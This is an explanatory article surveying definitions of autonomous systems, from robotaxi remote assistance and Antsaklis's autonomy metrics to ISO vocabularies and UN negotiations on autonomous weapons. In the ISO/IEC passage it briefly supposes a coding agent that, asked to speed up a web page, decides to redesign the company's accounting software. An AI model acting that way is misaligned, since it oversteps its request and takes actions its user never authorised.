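# What Counts as an Autonomous System: Definitions, Full Independence and Adjustable Levels

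## What the word "autonomous" means, and the terms needed to discuss it

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task with little or no human control while it works. People apply the label to robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, spacecraft, some weapons and software that writes other software. Engineers, lawmakers and philosophers define the term differently, and they disagree about how much human help a system can receive and still count as autonomous.

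Driverless taxis have made that disagreement public. The American company Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company put its service at more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Sometimes a car meets a situation its software cannot resolve. The newsletter Changing Lanes describes a construction zone where displaced and fallen cones leave it unclear which lane is closed. The car can then send a question to a remote staff member, who sends back an answer. This is called remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle from a distance while the vehicle continues to drive itself.

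Waymo and Senator Edward Markey disagree about whether cars that get help from remote staff are autonomous. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that its service does not rely on remote drivers. Its staff answer specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving system can use or reject their suggestions. Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance in early 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by his office, argues that if people frequently help these cars, the cars still depend heavily on human intervention, even though almost none of the companies allow remote steering. It argues that this dependence undermines the companies' claims about autonomy. In a letter to the federal road-safety regulator, Markey (2026) called the vehicles "human-assisted driving systems".

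### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The two sides agree on most of the facts about how the cars work, and much of their quarrel comes from the word "autonomous", which joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) separates two everyday senses of the word. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help. French speakers use *autonome* in this sense for a person who can live independently. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as when a country has an "autonomous region". Either can exist without the other, since an autonomous region may buy all its electricity from its neighbours and a person who needs nobody's help may still be under a curfew.

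The same distinction applies to machines. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, illustrate self-sufficiency with a Roomba, which vacuums a room without assistance, and the question of self-directedness with a Mars rover under the tight control of NASA engineers. For a designer, the distinction is roughly between capability, what a system can do, and permission, what people allow it to do without asking. Better engineering can raise capability, but people have to grant permission, and Bradshaw and colleagues add that people also remain responsible for the outcome.

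On this reading, Waymo is mostly defending the self-directedness of its cars, while Markey is attacking their self-sufficiency, and both could be right. Waymo (2024) had also made a claim about self-sufficiency, writing that its cars resolve the vast majority of situations that might call for remote assistance on their own. Outsiders cannot check how often the cars need help, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office. A car that is free to reject advice may also fail to reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal crash investigator's finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

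The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, looks instead at what the car does while it waits for an answer. If it keeps moving safely or brings itself to a safe stop, Smith would put it in a higher category of driving automation than if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they occasionally request confirmation first. The requests all came at once, a backlog formed, and some cars waited. At least part of the trouble, then, came from cars that could probably have handled the junction but waited for confirmation.

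Other researchers have arrived at similar pairs. *Autonomy Reconsidered* describes many definitions as combining a robot's capability with its reliance on a human partner. Many technical papers, though, leave the word undefined. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 238 used "autonomous" or a related word only as a label, while 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those 235, the definition concerned how little a human operator does while the robot is running.

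This vagueness causes problems for research. Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced their trust. They attribute the difference to what the experimenters varied, which was the amount of human intervention in one study and the robot's apparent mental abilities in the other.

Philosophers often require more for autonomy than either of the everyday senses does. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, reserves full autonomy in the philosophical sense for an agent that can arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. For Wheeler, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are autonomous only in a "milder sense", because people give them significant control within their domains. The dispute over robotaxis is entirely about this milder sense.

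### The two-axis diagram

Bradshaw and colleagues use their two senses of autonomy as the axes of a diagram, with self-sufficiency running from left to right and self-directedness from bottom to top. They label each corner with a problem for the people who design or use the machine.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust | Not well understood |
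| **Low self-directedness** | Burden | Under-reliance |

Over-trust means letting a machine act more freely than its competence in the situation warrants. Waymo's freeway service is a plausible case. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and to corrective actions by the company. Nusca also reports Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. If this was over-trust, it concerned particular freeway hazards rather than driving in general. The regulator reduced the cars' permission until the company can demonstrate the capability, and Waymo is still testing on freeways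 with specialists behind the wheel.

The early Mars rovers were the opposite case. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do, because a mistake would have been so expensive, and a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. The term "under-reliance" is best read as describing unused capability, not necessarily an error, since such caution may have been reasonable with a vehicle that nobody could reach to repair.

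*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the other two corners with a single piece of software. In its experiment, 24 students in Delft each worked with a software partner to collect coloured blocks from nine simulated rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its own room. In the most restricted condition, the student had to order every step: go to a room, enter it, pick up a block, put it down. This condition illustrates burden, where the machine can do little unaided and may decide nothing, so the person has to think for both. The students' rankings and a count of their commands both showed that the burden fell as the partner took over more of the task.

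In the freest condition, one command set the partner working until the job was finished. The experimenters had programmed it to make no mistakes, and it made none. The students nevertheless ranked this condition worst for knowing what their partner was doing or would do next. The two players also wasted effort by holding blocks of the same colour far more often than in the other conditions, and the partner blocked the student's way into a room most often. This condition sits in the upper right corner of the diagram, which Johnson and colleagues label "opaque", where the machine is capable and free but the people around it cannot follow what it is doing.

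The experimenters had deliberately limited the partner to reporting when it completed a task. Their result therefore concerns independence without communication, and does not show that a capable machine has to be opaque. The underlying problem is interdependence, the ways people and machines rely on each other to complete shared work. The partner could fetch a block without help, but the student still needed to know which block it was after. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow the phrase "strong silent automation" for machines like this. They advise designers to move up the diagonal of the diagram, raising capability and freedom together, while making the machine easier to observe and predict.

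### Four systems

Four systems between them raise most of the questions that people ask about autonomy.

A thermostat switches heating on and off to hold a room at a chosen temperature. It does this without help or approval, but Bradshaw and colleagues note that a household model would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver when it is within its operational design domain, which is the places, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. Remote assistants advise it, and other staff deal with crashes and emergency services.

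An air-defence system uses radar to find incoming aircraft and missiles, then launches interceptors at them. Its crew may have only seconds to judge a target, and a wrong judgement can kill people aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions toward a goal over several steps. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. Given a request in ordinary language, it reads a program's files, edits them, runs tests and tries again when the tests fail. Its user can usually choose which of these actions it may take without asking.

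### Where automation ends

Automation means using a machine to perform a function that a person could perform. All four systems automate something. Engineers usually use "autonomous" to mean more than that, and the glossary entry *Autonomous systems*, from the German research institute bidt, gives a common version of the distinction. Fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control, but few people call them autonomous. On this account, autonomous systems can also handle tasks so complex that programmers cannot write down in advance what to do in every situation, so even the developers cannot always predict what the system will do.

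By this test a thermostat is merely automated and a coding agent is autonomous. But the test doesn't measure how much control a human has. It still counts a coding agent as autonomous if the agent must stop for permission before every command, and it excludes a thermostat that acts without anyone's approval. Bradshaw and colleagues, who start from the two everyday senses, say the thermostat has an "admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its small task.

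The boundary can be disputed in other ways too. A robotaxi seems to fall on both sides of it, because a programmer could write the rule "treat a dark signal as a four-way stop" in advance, but not a rule for making sense of a half-collapsed row of cones. The definitions that bidt collects also contradict one another, for example on whether an autonomous system works toward goals that people have set or can change its own goals. bidt doubts that the method of programming should matter much morally. If a machine kills someone, the relatives will probably care little whether its behaviour came from written rules or from machine learning, and they may want to know whom to hold responsible. To work that out, it helps to ask what part a person had in the particular decision.

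### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role in a decision refer to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out.

A system has a human in the loop when it cannot act until a person approves or decides. May Mobility (2026), a company that runs driverless shuttles and taxis, told Senator Markey that its remote staff can suggest or approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. When a vehicle proposes such a choice and waits for approval, the person is in the loop for that choice. The driving software must still check the approved plan, and can reject or delay it if conditions on the road have changed.

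When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" feature for private cars works this way. The software drives, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that it requires constant human supervision despite its name.

A human is out of the loop when they neither approve the system's actions nor supervise them as they happen. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft without such oversight, because a signal takes too long to travel to Earth and back for ground controllers to handle an urgent fault. People still built the spacecraft and chose their missions.

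These phrases describe a person's relation to one decision, so several of them can apply to a single machine. Nobody continuously watches a Waymo car, so people are out of the loop for ordinary steering and braking. When the same car waits at a dark junction until someone confirms that it may go, that person is in the loop during the wait, whatever the company calls the job. A programmer can make a coding agent ask before each command in the morning, watch it run freely after lunch and leave it alone overnight. A system has adjustable autonomy if its level of autonomy can change while it is running.

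### Questions for someone who has to decide

A regulator, buyer or engineer who has to make a decision about such a system can now break "is it autonomous?" into questions that have answers:

- Which definition does the contract, standard or law in front of them use, and does the system meet it?
- If the maker claims full autonomy, meaning that the system needs no human involvement in its task, what exactly is the task, under what conditions, and who is helping out of sight?
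- How much does the system do without people? Engineers often answer with a level of autonomy, a position on an ordered scale, and it matters whether the scale suits the machine.
- How much should it do without people, given what its mistakes would cost and who would bear them?
- Should that amount change during operation, and who or what may change it?
- Does the person who is supposed to oversee the system have the time, the information and the means to alter what it does?

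## Choosing a technical definition

Technical definitions of autonomy differ largely because people wrote them to solve different problems. The committee that wrote the international vocabulary for robotics had to separate robots from other machinery, while the biologist Francisco Varela wanted to say what distinguishes a living cell from a machine. If a contract calls for an "autonomous" system without defining the term, the word could have either meaning or several others, and a machine can easily meet one definition but not another.

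### Operating without a human

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". It then uses the term to define a robot, which is a programmed mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. A person has to steer a remote-controlled arm throughout its work, so the standard classes the arm as a "robotic device" and not as a robot.

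The condition about sensing rules out some machines that work alone, such as a timer that runs a lawn sprinkler for ten minutes whatever the weather. The phrase "intended tasks" allows someone other than the machine to choose the task. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition and also describes an "autonomous mode", in which a robot carries out its assigned mission without direct human intervention. Its example is a service robot waiting for a command.

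Researchers who study how people work with robots use similar wording. In a widely used 2014 framework, Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers define a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can sense, plan and act toward a task-specific goal without external control. They allow the goal to come from a person or the robot.

*What is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) offers a version that also suits software. An agent is autonomous with respect to a task if it can turn a request for it into a successful sequence of actions without user intervention. For example, a passenger asks to go to the airport, and the car works out the steering and braking. Molina calls the distance between the request and the actions the "abstraction gap". In a thermostat the gap is very narrow, since "keep the room at 21 degrees" translates almost directly into switching the heater on or off. That may be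 why many people hesitate to call a thermostat autonomous even though it meets the definition.

None of these definitions settles what counts as intervention. When a remote assistant tells a robotaxi which lane is closed, readers will disagree about whether a human is intervening in the task or the car is gathering information. Some researchers therefore base their scales on the user's role in the work, as in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

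### Achieving goals under uncertainty

Panos Antsaklis, a control engineer at the University of Notre Dame, wanted a definition that would let engineers compare different machines. In *Defining Autonomy and Measuring its Levels* (2019), he calls a system autonomous with respect to a set of goals G, under a set of uncertainties U, if it can achieve every goal in G under every uncertainty in U, "by itself, without external intervention".

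The uncertainties are the unpredictable things, inside the machine or around it, that affect the goal. For a car's cruise control, the goal is a steady speed, and the uncertainties include hills, wind and a cold engine. If there were no uncertainties, an engineer could program every movement beforehand. An airport train on a closed track faces few, mainly the flow of passengers through its doors. A city car has to deal with pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. Calling both "autonomous" tells a reader little unless the writer also states the goals and conditions. In *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy*, Antsaklis (2020) compares "autonomous" used on its own with "optimal", since anything can be optimal with respect to something.

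The definition is strict because a system fails it for any set of uncertainties that includes even one it cannot handle. Antsaklis relaxes this by letting engineers include a probability in the goal. For example, a buyer could ask for a car that completes 99.9% of its trips unaided, and test for that.

Antsaklis's definition does not depend on how a system achieves its goals. The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis starts from a similar definition but also considers how the system works internally. *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (Sifakis, 2018) describes autonomy as the capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. The paper lists five functions that make this possible: interpreting sensor data, maintaining a model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adjusting one's own behaviour.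 An autonomous agent performs at least one of these functions.

Sifakis calls a thermostat automated but not autonomous because it performs none of the functions he requires for autonomy. Its goal is fixed, it follows a two-state rule, and its temperature readings need no interpretation. Antsaklis uses the thermostat as an example of a system with a low level of autonomy. The two engineers agree about what a thermostat does but disagree about whether a system needs a minimum set of internal functions to be autonomous.

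### Measuring autonomy with goals and uncertainties

Antsaklis also turns the definition into a measure. Let $M_G$ stand for the goals a system achieves, taking account of their number, importance and complexity. Let $M_U$ stand for the uncertainties under which it achieves them, taking account of their number, size and frequency. The level of autonomy is then

$$L = M_G \times M_U$$

A cruise control's $L$ rises if it can handle steeper hills, which increases $M_U$, or if it also keeps a safe distance from the car in front, which increases $M_G$.

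A second version counts help instead. Antsaklis assumes that the more outside intervention a system needs, the less uncertainty it can handle by itself, so that $M_I \times M_U = 1$, where $M_I$ measures the intervention. Substituting this into the first formula gives

$$L = M_G / M_I$$

With a basic thermostat, residents have to change the setting when they go out or go to bed. A smart thermostat that detects whether anyone is home can achieve the same goal of comfort with low energy use while needing fewer adjustments from residents. It therefore has a higher level of autonomy.

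Neither quantity has a natural unit, and an appendix to the 2019 report shows how much the choice of scale matters. In it, Antsaklis scores the six levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body that avoids the word "autonomous". The goal at every level is to drive as well as a person under any normal road conditions, so $M_G$ is always 10. Antsaklis spaces the uncertainties almost evenly in the first calculation and the interventions almost evenly in the second.

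| Driving level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties handled ($M_U$) | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| L = goals × uncertainties | 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Interventions needed ($M_I$) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| L = goals ÷ interventions | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 | 100 |

Both calculations put the levels in the same order, but level 5 scores a quarter higher than level 4 in one and twenty times higher in the other. The gaps between scores therefore depend on the calculation and aren't facts about cars. Multiplying also hides differences between machines. One that scores 8 for goals and 2 for uncertainties gets the same result as one that scores 2 for goals and 8 for uncertainties, although a buyer would use them for quite different jobs.

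The measure is most reliable when one system does everything another does and more. Antsaklis concedes that systems are harder to compare when their goals differ, and Sifakis ranks only agents with identical goals. There is no good way to say, for example, whether a coding agent is more autonomous than a robotaxi.

Whether a system counts as autonomous also depends on where one draws its boundary. Antsaklis points out that a car with its driver has a high level of autonomy, while the car without the driver has a lower one. Likewise, a robotaxi with its remote assistants can handle more uncertainty than the car alone. A company's claim about autonomy can therefore be true of its "service" but false of its "vehicles".

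### Changing the goal, or choosing it

In 2022 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989), a separate vocabulary for AI intended to support other standards. It defines autonomy much more strictly, reserving the term for a system capable of "modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that operates under such constraints is "heteronomous". One that works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated".

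ISO's two vocabularies therefore conflict. A robotaxi that crosses town unaided shows autonomy under the robotics standard but automation under the AI standard. Other bodies use "autonomy" more loosely than the AI standard. The OECD and the European Union describe AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy", as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts, whereas the ISO/IEC note uses "varying levels of automation".

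The AI standard also conflicts with definitions in which people supply the goal, two of which bidt quotes. For acatech, the German academy of engineering, an autonomous system achieves a "predetermined goal" without human control or detailed programming. A framework for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology refers to goals "assigned by its human operator(s)". A machine that pursues the goal it was given can meet both definitions, but it meets ISO/IEC's only if it can also change that goal. ISO/IEC also defines an AI system with reference to "human-defined objectives". Its two definitions are compatible only if people set the objectives at the start and the system can change them later.

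Under the ISO/IEC definition, autonomy can look like a malfunction. If a user asks a coding agent to speed up a web page and it decides to redesign the company's accounting software, it is closer to being autonomous than an agent that does what the user wanted. Deciding to write a test first would not count, because the test is a sub-goal that serves the request. Most developers of AI agents use the word differently. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying autonomous AI agents, requires that they plan several steps toward "user-specified goals" and act without approval for each step, which would also be automation under the ISO/IEC definition.

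The computer scientists Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno use a still stricter definition. Their theory of how software agents interact allows one agent to take on a goal from another, so it has to explain where goals originate. According to the summary of their work in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007), autonomous agents generate their own goals from their own motivations. Autonomy in this sense does not come in degrees.

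*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the two sides of this divide weak and strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy chooses the means to a goal that comes from outside, while one with strong autonomy also sets its own goals and values. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), people must set the goals and rules of all so-called autonomous systems from outside. If that is right, every machine now in use has weak autonomy at most. It is hard to decide when a goal counts as a system's own, since one can trace anything a machine pursues back to its construction or training.

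### Independence from a particular party

One way to avoid that difficulty is to ask whom the system depends on, regardless of where its goals come from. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied dependence and power among agents, developed a model of autonomy with Rino Falcone. Sanchis describes it as a three-part relation in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B.

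The three-part form works well for cases that a plain yes or no gets wrong. A robotaxi is autonomous from its passenger about steering but not about the destination. In a confusing construction zone, it may not be autonomous from its remote assistant about which lane to take. A coding agent may choose which files to edit without its user's input, yet depend for every step on the company that hosts its AI model.

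The drawback is that the model can't be used to judge whether a system is autonomous overall, only whether it is autonomous with respect to a particular party and goal. Sanchis also notes that models of this kind assume agents with some sort of intelligence. Applying the relation to a thermostat therefore stretches that assumption.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a stricter relational test, based on authority. Under this test, an agent is autonomous when no one holds an operative mandate over it. An operative mandate is a revocable authorisation to act on another party's behalf. The origin of the agent's goals is irrelevant, so if one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step, even if its builder gave it all its goals. A car is "delegated" rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override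 the trip, however well it drives.

On this view, the power to shut a system down is not a mandate, so a program that nobody directs would be autonomous even if an engineer could unplug it at any moment. That is a reasonable way to classify forms of agency, but anyone concerned with safety would need to ask separately whether someone can shut the system down.

### Learning and self-maintenance

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, tie autonomy to learning. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. The designer's assumptions will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that cannot correct them will keep making the same mistakes. They do not expect an agent to be fully autonomous from the start. A designer can reasonably give it some initial knowledge, much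 as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive while they learn.

A basic thermostat fails the textbook's test because its rule never changes. One that learns when a household gets up has a little autonomy in this sense. A coding agent is hard to classify. It reacts to what it perceives, for example by reading an error message and trying a different repair, but the AI model behind it usually stays the same from one job to the next. Its skill comes from training on enormous amounts of text and code, and the test is not very clear about whether that training counts as the agent's experience or the designer's preparation.

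Varela's definition of autonomy came from biology. He and Humberto Maturana described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the cell together, and the membrane keeps in the chemicals that build it. Varela later generalised this idea, defining autonomous systems as networks of processes that continually produce one another and together form a distinct unit. A robot doesn't meet this definition, however well it performs, because factories make its parts and technicians replace them.

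Some later theorists dropped the requirement of self-production and kept only self-maintenance. The opinion paper *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy* (Lodwich, 2016) follows them and treats autonomy as the ability to maintain a structure in a changing environment. Lodwich accepts the odd result that a rock has some autonomy, since it keeps its shape against most disturbances. A ring of loose stones on a table has none, because a puff of wind can break it up. This definition covers almost everything and gives an engineer little help in choosing between two robots.

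Tom Froese, Nathaniel Virgo and Eduardo Izquierdo reviewed these uses in 2007 for researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry. They separated behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system acts, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself. People who focus on behaviour tend to see a difference of degree between robots and animals, while those who focus on self-production tend to see a sharp divide. On their account, both groups can be right because they are describing different properties.

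### Four systems under eight definitions

The table applies these definitions to the four recurring systems. For this comparison, the thermostat is a basic one, the robotaxi is carrying a passenger within its operational design domain, and the air-defence system is in a mode that lets it fire unless its crew stop it. The coding agent has a task from its user and permission to work without asking.

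| Definition | Thermostat | Robotaxi | Air-defence system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performs its task without human intervention | Pass: it senses the room and switches the heating | Pass on an unaided trip; doubtful if it has to wait for a remote assistant | Pass in this mode; fail if the crew must approve each launch | Pass between the request and the finished code |
| Achieves its goals under stated uncertainties | Pass in an ordinary house; fail in Antarctica | Pass for the roads and weather it handles unaided | Pass only if it reliably tells enemy aircraft from others | Pass for the kinds of task it reliably completes |
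| Performs at least one of five internal functions | Fail: it follows a fixed rule | Pass: it interprets images and plans a path | Pass: it interprets radar signals | Pass: it plans its own steps |
| Can change its goal or domain of use | Fail: residents set the temperature | Fail: the passenger picks the destination and the company the service area | Fail: commanders decide what it defends | Fail in normal use: it works on the user's request |
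| Generates goals from its own motivations | Fail: it has no motivations | Fail: its trips start with a customer | Fail: its targets follow from its assignment | Fail: its sub-goals serve the request |
| Is independent of a named party about a named goal | Pass from residents about when to heat; fail about how warm | Pass from the passenger about steering; fail about the destination | Pass from the crew about when to fire; fail about what to defend | Pass from the user about which files to edit; fail about the purpose |
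| Relies on its own experience over its designer's knowledge | Fail: its rule never changes | Mostly fail: engineers train it before the trip | Mostly fail: people supply the criteria for targets | Disputed: it adapts during a task but may keep nothing afterwards |
| Produces and maintains itself | Fail: a factory made it | Fail: technicians repair it | Fail: crews maintain and reload it | Fail: people run the computers it needs |

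The thermostat is by far the simplest of the four machines, but it passes three of the eight tests. Some researchers knowingly accept that a thermostat can count as autonomous. Sanchis reports that Nicholas Jennings and Michael Wooldridge, who did much to establish the study of software agents, counted a simple thermostat as an autonomous agent. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's definition also includes a thermostat but excludes a payroll program.

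The coding agent clearly fails three tests, and it would still fail them if it were better at programming. A more skilful agent still works on its user's request and runs on machines that other people maintain. Skill matters most in the second row, where a better agent can complete more kinds of task under less predictable conditions.

The robotaxi and the air-defence system have mixed results for a different reason. Whether they pass depends on what a person is doing at the time, so the same hardware can pass in one mode and fail in another.

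### How far researchers agree

*Self-X Characterization of Autonomous Systems* (Miadowicz, Maldonado Quinto and Felderer, 2024), a systematic review from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), found that definitions of autonomous systems share a core but otherwise differ considerably. Most of the authors it discusses require an autonomous system to reach its goals despite uncertain surroundings, with little or no human influence. Many also agree that every autonomous system is a control system, because it senses, decides and acts.

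Those authors disagree about whether learning is essential and how much human influence is acceptable. Some require complete independence from people, while others give people a central role for the sake of safety, security or avoiding bias. This part of the review summarises selected works without counting opinions, so it cannot show how large the majority is.

The systematic part of the review covered "self-x" terms, such as self-healing and self-organisation, which engineers use to list what an autonomous system should be able to do. Miadowicz and colleagues collected 150 papers and used a program to extract 184 different terms from them. Only 34 appeared in three or more papers, and merging near-synonyms such as self-healing and self-repair reduced these to 21.

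The search had looked for papers that mention self-x properties, so it is unsurprising that 142 of the 150 papers used such terms. However, 150 of the terms appeared in only one or two papers, which suggests that researchers do not share a standard vocabulary. Even popular terms are classified inconsistently. In one model, self-optimisation is a major characteristic of an autonomous system, while in another it is a minor part of adaptability.

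### One definition or several

Antsaklis wants engineers to agree on a common definition, because people often mean different things by "autonomous system". Miadowicz and colleagues add that researchers in separate fields describe the same ability in different words, which makes it hard to compare their systems or combine their progress. A common definition could also prevent confusion like the conflicting studies of trust that Kim and colleagues pointed out.

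However, a definition that suits one job may be useless for another. Molina accepts that the concept allows different definitions in different theoretical frameworks. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* observes that definitions exist mainly for specific uses in heavily standardised settings, such as factories, air travel and railways. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and uses "agency" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably, because autonomy was the only part of agency that its scenarios varied. That choice was sensible for the experiment but would be a poor basis for a safety standard.

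The two positions are closer than they look, because Antsaklis's common definition leaves the goals and the uncertainties open, so people can share it and still fill it in to suit their own purposes. It is the best starting point for most decisions about buying or approving a machine, because the writer has to state the conditions. But someone worried that a system might abandon its assignment still needs ISO/IEC's test, and a biologist studying the origin of life needs something like Varela's definition.

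Whichever definition they prefer, people who have to describe a system can avoid most misunderstandings by writing down four things:

1. The task, including how well and how often the system must succeed.
2. The party from whom the system is independent, such as a driver, a remote assistant or the company that runs it.
3. The person or system that sets the goal, and whether the machine can change it.
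4. The conditions under which the claim holds, and the help that people give within them.

A description of a robotaxi might read: "In this city, in dry weather, the car completes 99% of its trips without a driver or a remote assistant. The passenger chooses the destination, and the car cannot change it. On the remaining trips, remote staff respond to the car's requests for help or a crew collects it." A description of a coding agent might read: "The agent repairs failing tests in this program without asking its user to approve each step. The user chooses which tests to repair and reviews the changes before customers receive them." A reader can check every part of both descriptions, and neither uses the word "autonomous".

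## Reading the definitions in laws and treaty drafts

A legal definition of autonomy determines who has duties. If a weapon meets the definition, an army may have to put it through extra reviews or give it up. If a car meets it, the person in the driver's seat may no longer be responsible for the driving. Governments therefore argue over small differences in wording. On 31 August 2026, in the last week of three years of talks in Geneva, diplomats debated whether a text on autonomous weapons should refer to a "specific group of targets" or a "group of specific targets", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

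### Weapons that select and engage

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon rely on the verbs "select" and "engage". The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines one as a weapon system that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. This version dates from January 2023, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) still cited it in August 2026. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the department should update its definitions without replacing them.

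The word "further" in the directive's definition means that human decisions made before activation do not stop a weapon from counting as autonomous. The definition expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who supervises the weapon and can override it. The directive separately classifies weapons meant to engage only targets an operator has selected as "semi-autonomous".

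An air-defence system in its automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon under US policy, but the label has modest consequences. The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised systems that fire at missiles and other equipment to protect crewed ships and staffed bases from sudden attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses the same two verbs in its 2026 definition. As quoted by Sari, it covers weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. Sari gives the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980 and has long met this kind of definition. It searches for threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, without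 operator input during the engagement.

Governments have not agreed on what selecting a target involves. Suppose an operator sets a weapon to find vehicles of a certain type, and the weapon finds one and attacks it. If selecting includes choosing the type of vehicle, the operator and the weapon selected the target together, and a government could argue that its weapon selects nothing by itself. If selecting means only picking out the individual vehicle, the weapon selected the target alone.

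### Describing a target and choosing one

That ambiguity shaped the definition that a UN group of governmental experts negotiated from 2024 to 2026. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator taking part in those tasks.

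The group had removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Some participants feared that the extra verb would shrink the category. Someone always has to tell the weapon what a tank or a missile looks like, so a government could claim that its weapon does not identify targets unaided. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair addressed this fear by adding a subparagraph that keeps a weapon in the category even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. A few observers still thought the subparagraph inadequate.

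The reasoning behind the subparagraph is that describing a type of target does not identify a particular one. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law, gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. An army can decide in advance that such launchers are lawful targets, but someone or something must still determine whether the object a sensor has just found is a launcher or an ice-cream van. In an air-defence system, people might supply the speeds and radar signatures of hostile missiles, but the machine determines that a particular dot on the radar is one. If supplying a description were enough to exclude a weapon from the category, almost no weapons would remain in it.

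The final version, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, also has an exception for targets that people have chosen. Hours before the adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A class of targets within which the machine decides what to attack does not qualify, so a weapon that searches for members of such a class remains covered.

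Bangladesh had preferred "group of specific targets", to make clear that people choose each member of the group. Ireland worried about the exception itself, because an operator's judgement becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. For example, a commander might choose to attack a column of ammunition trucks, but would no longer make that choice if refugees joined the column before the weapon arrived.

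### "And" or "or"

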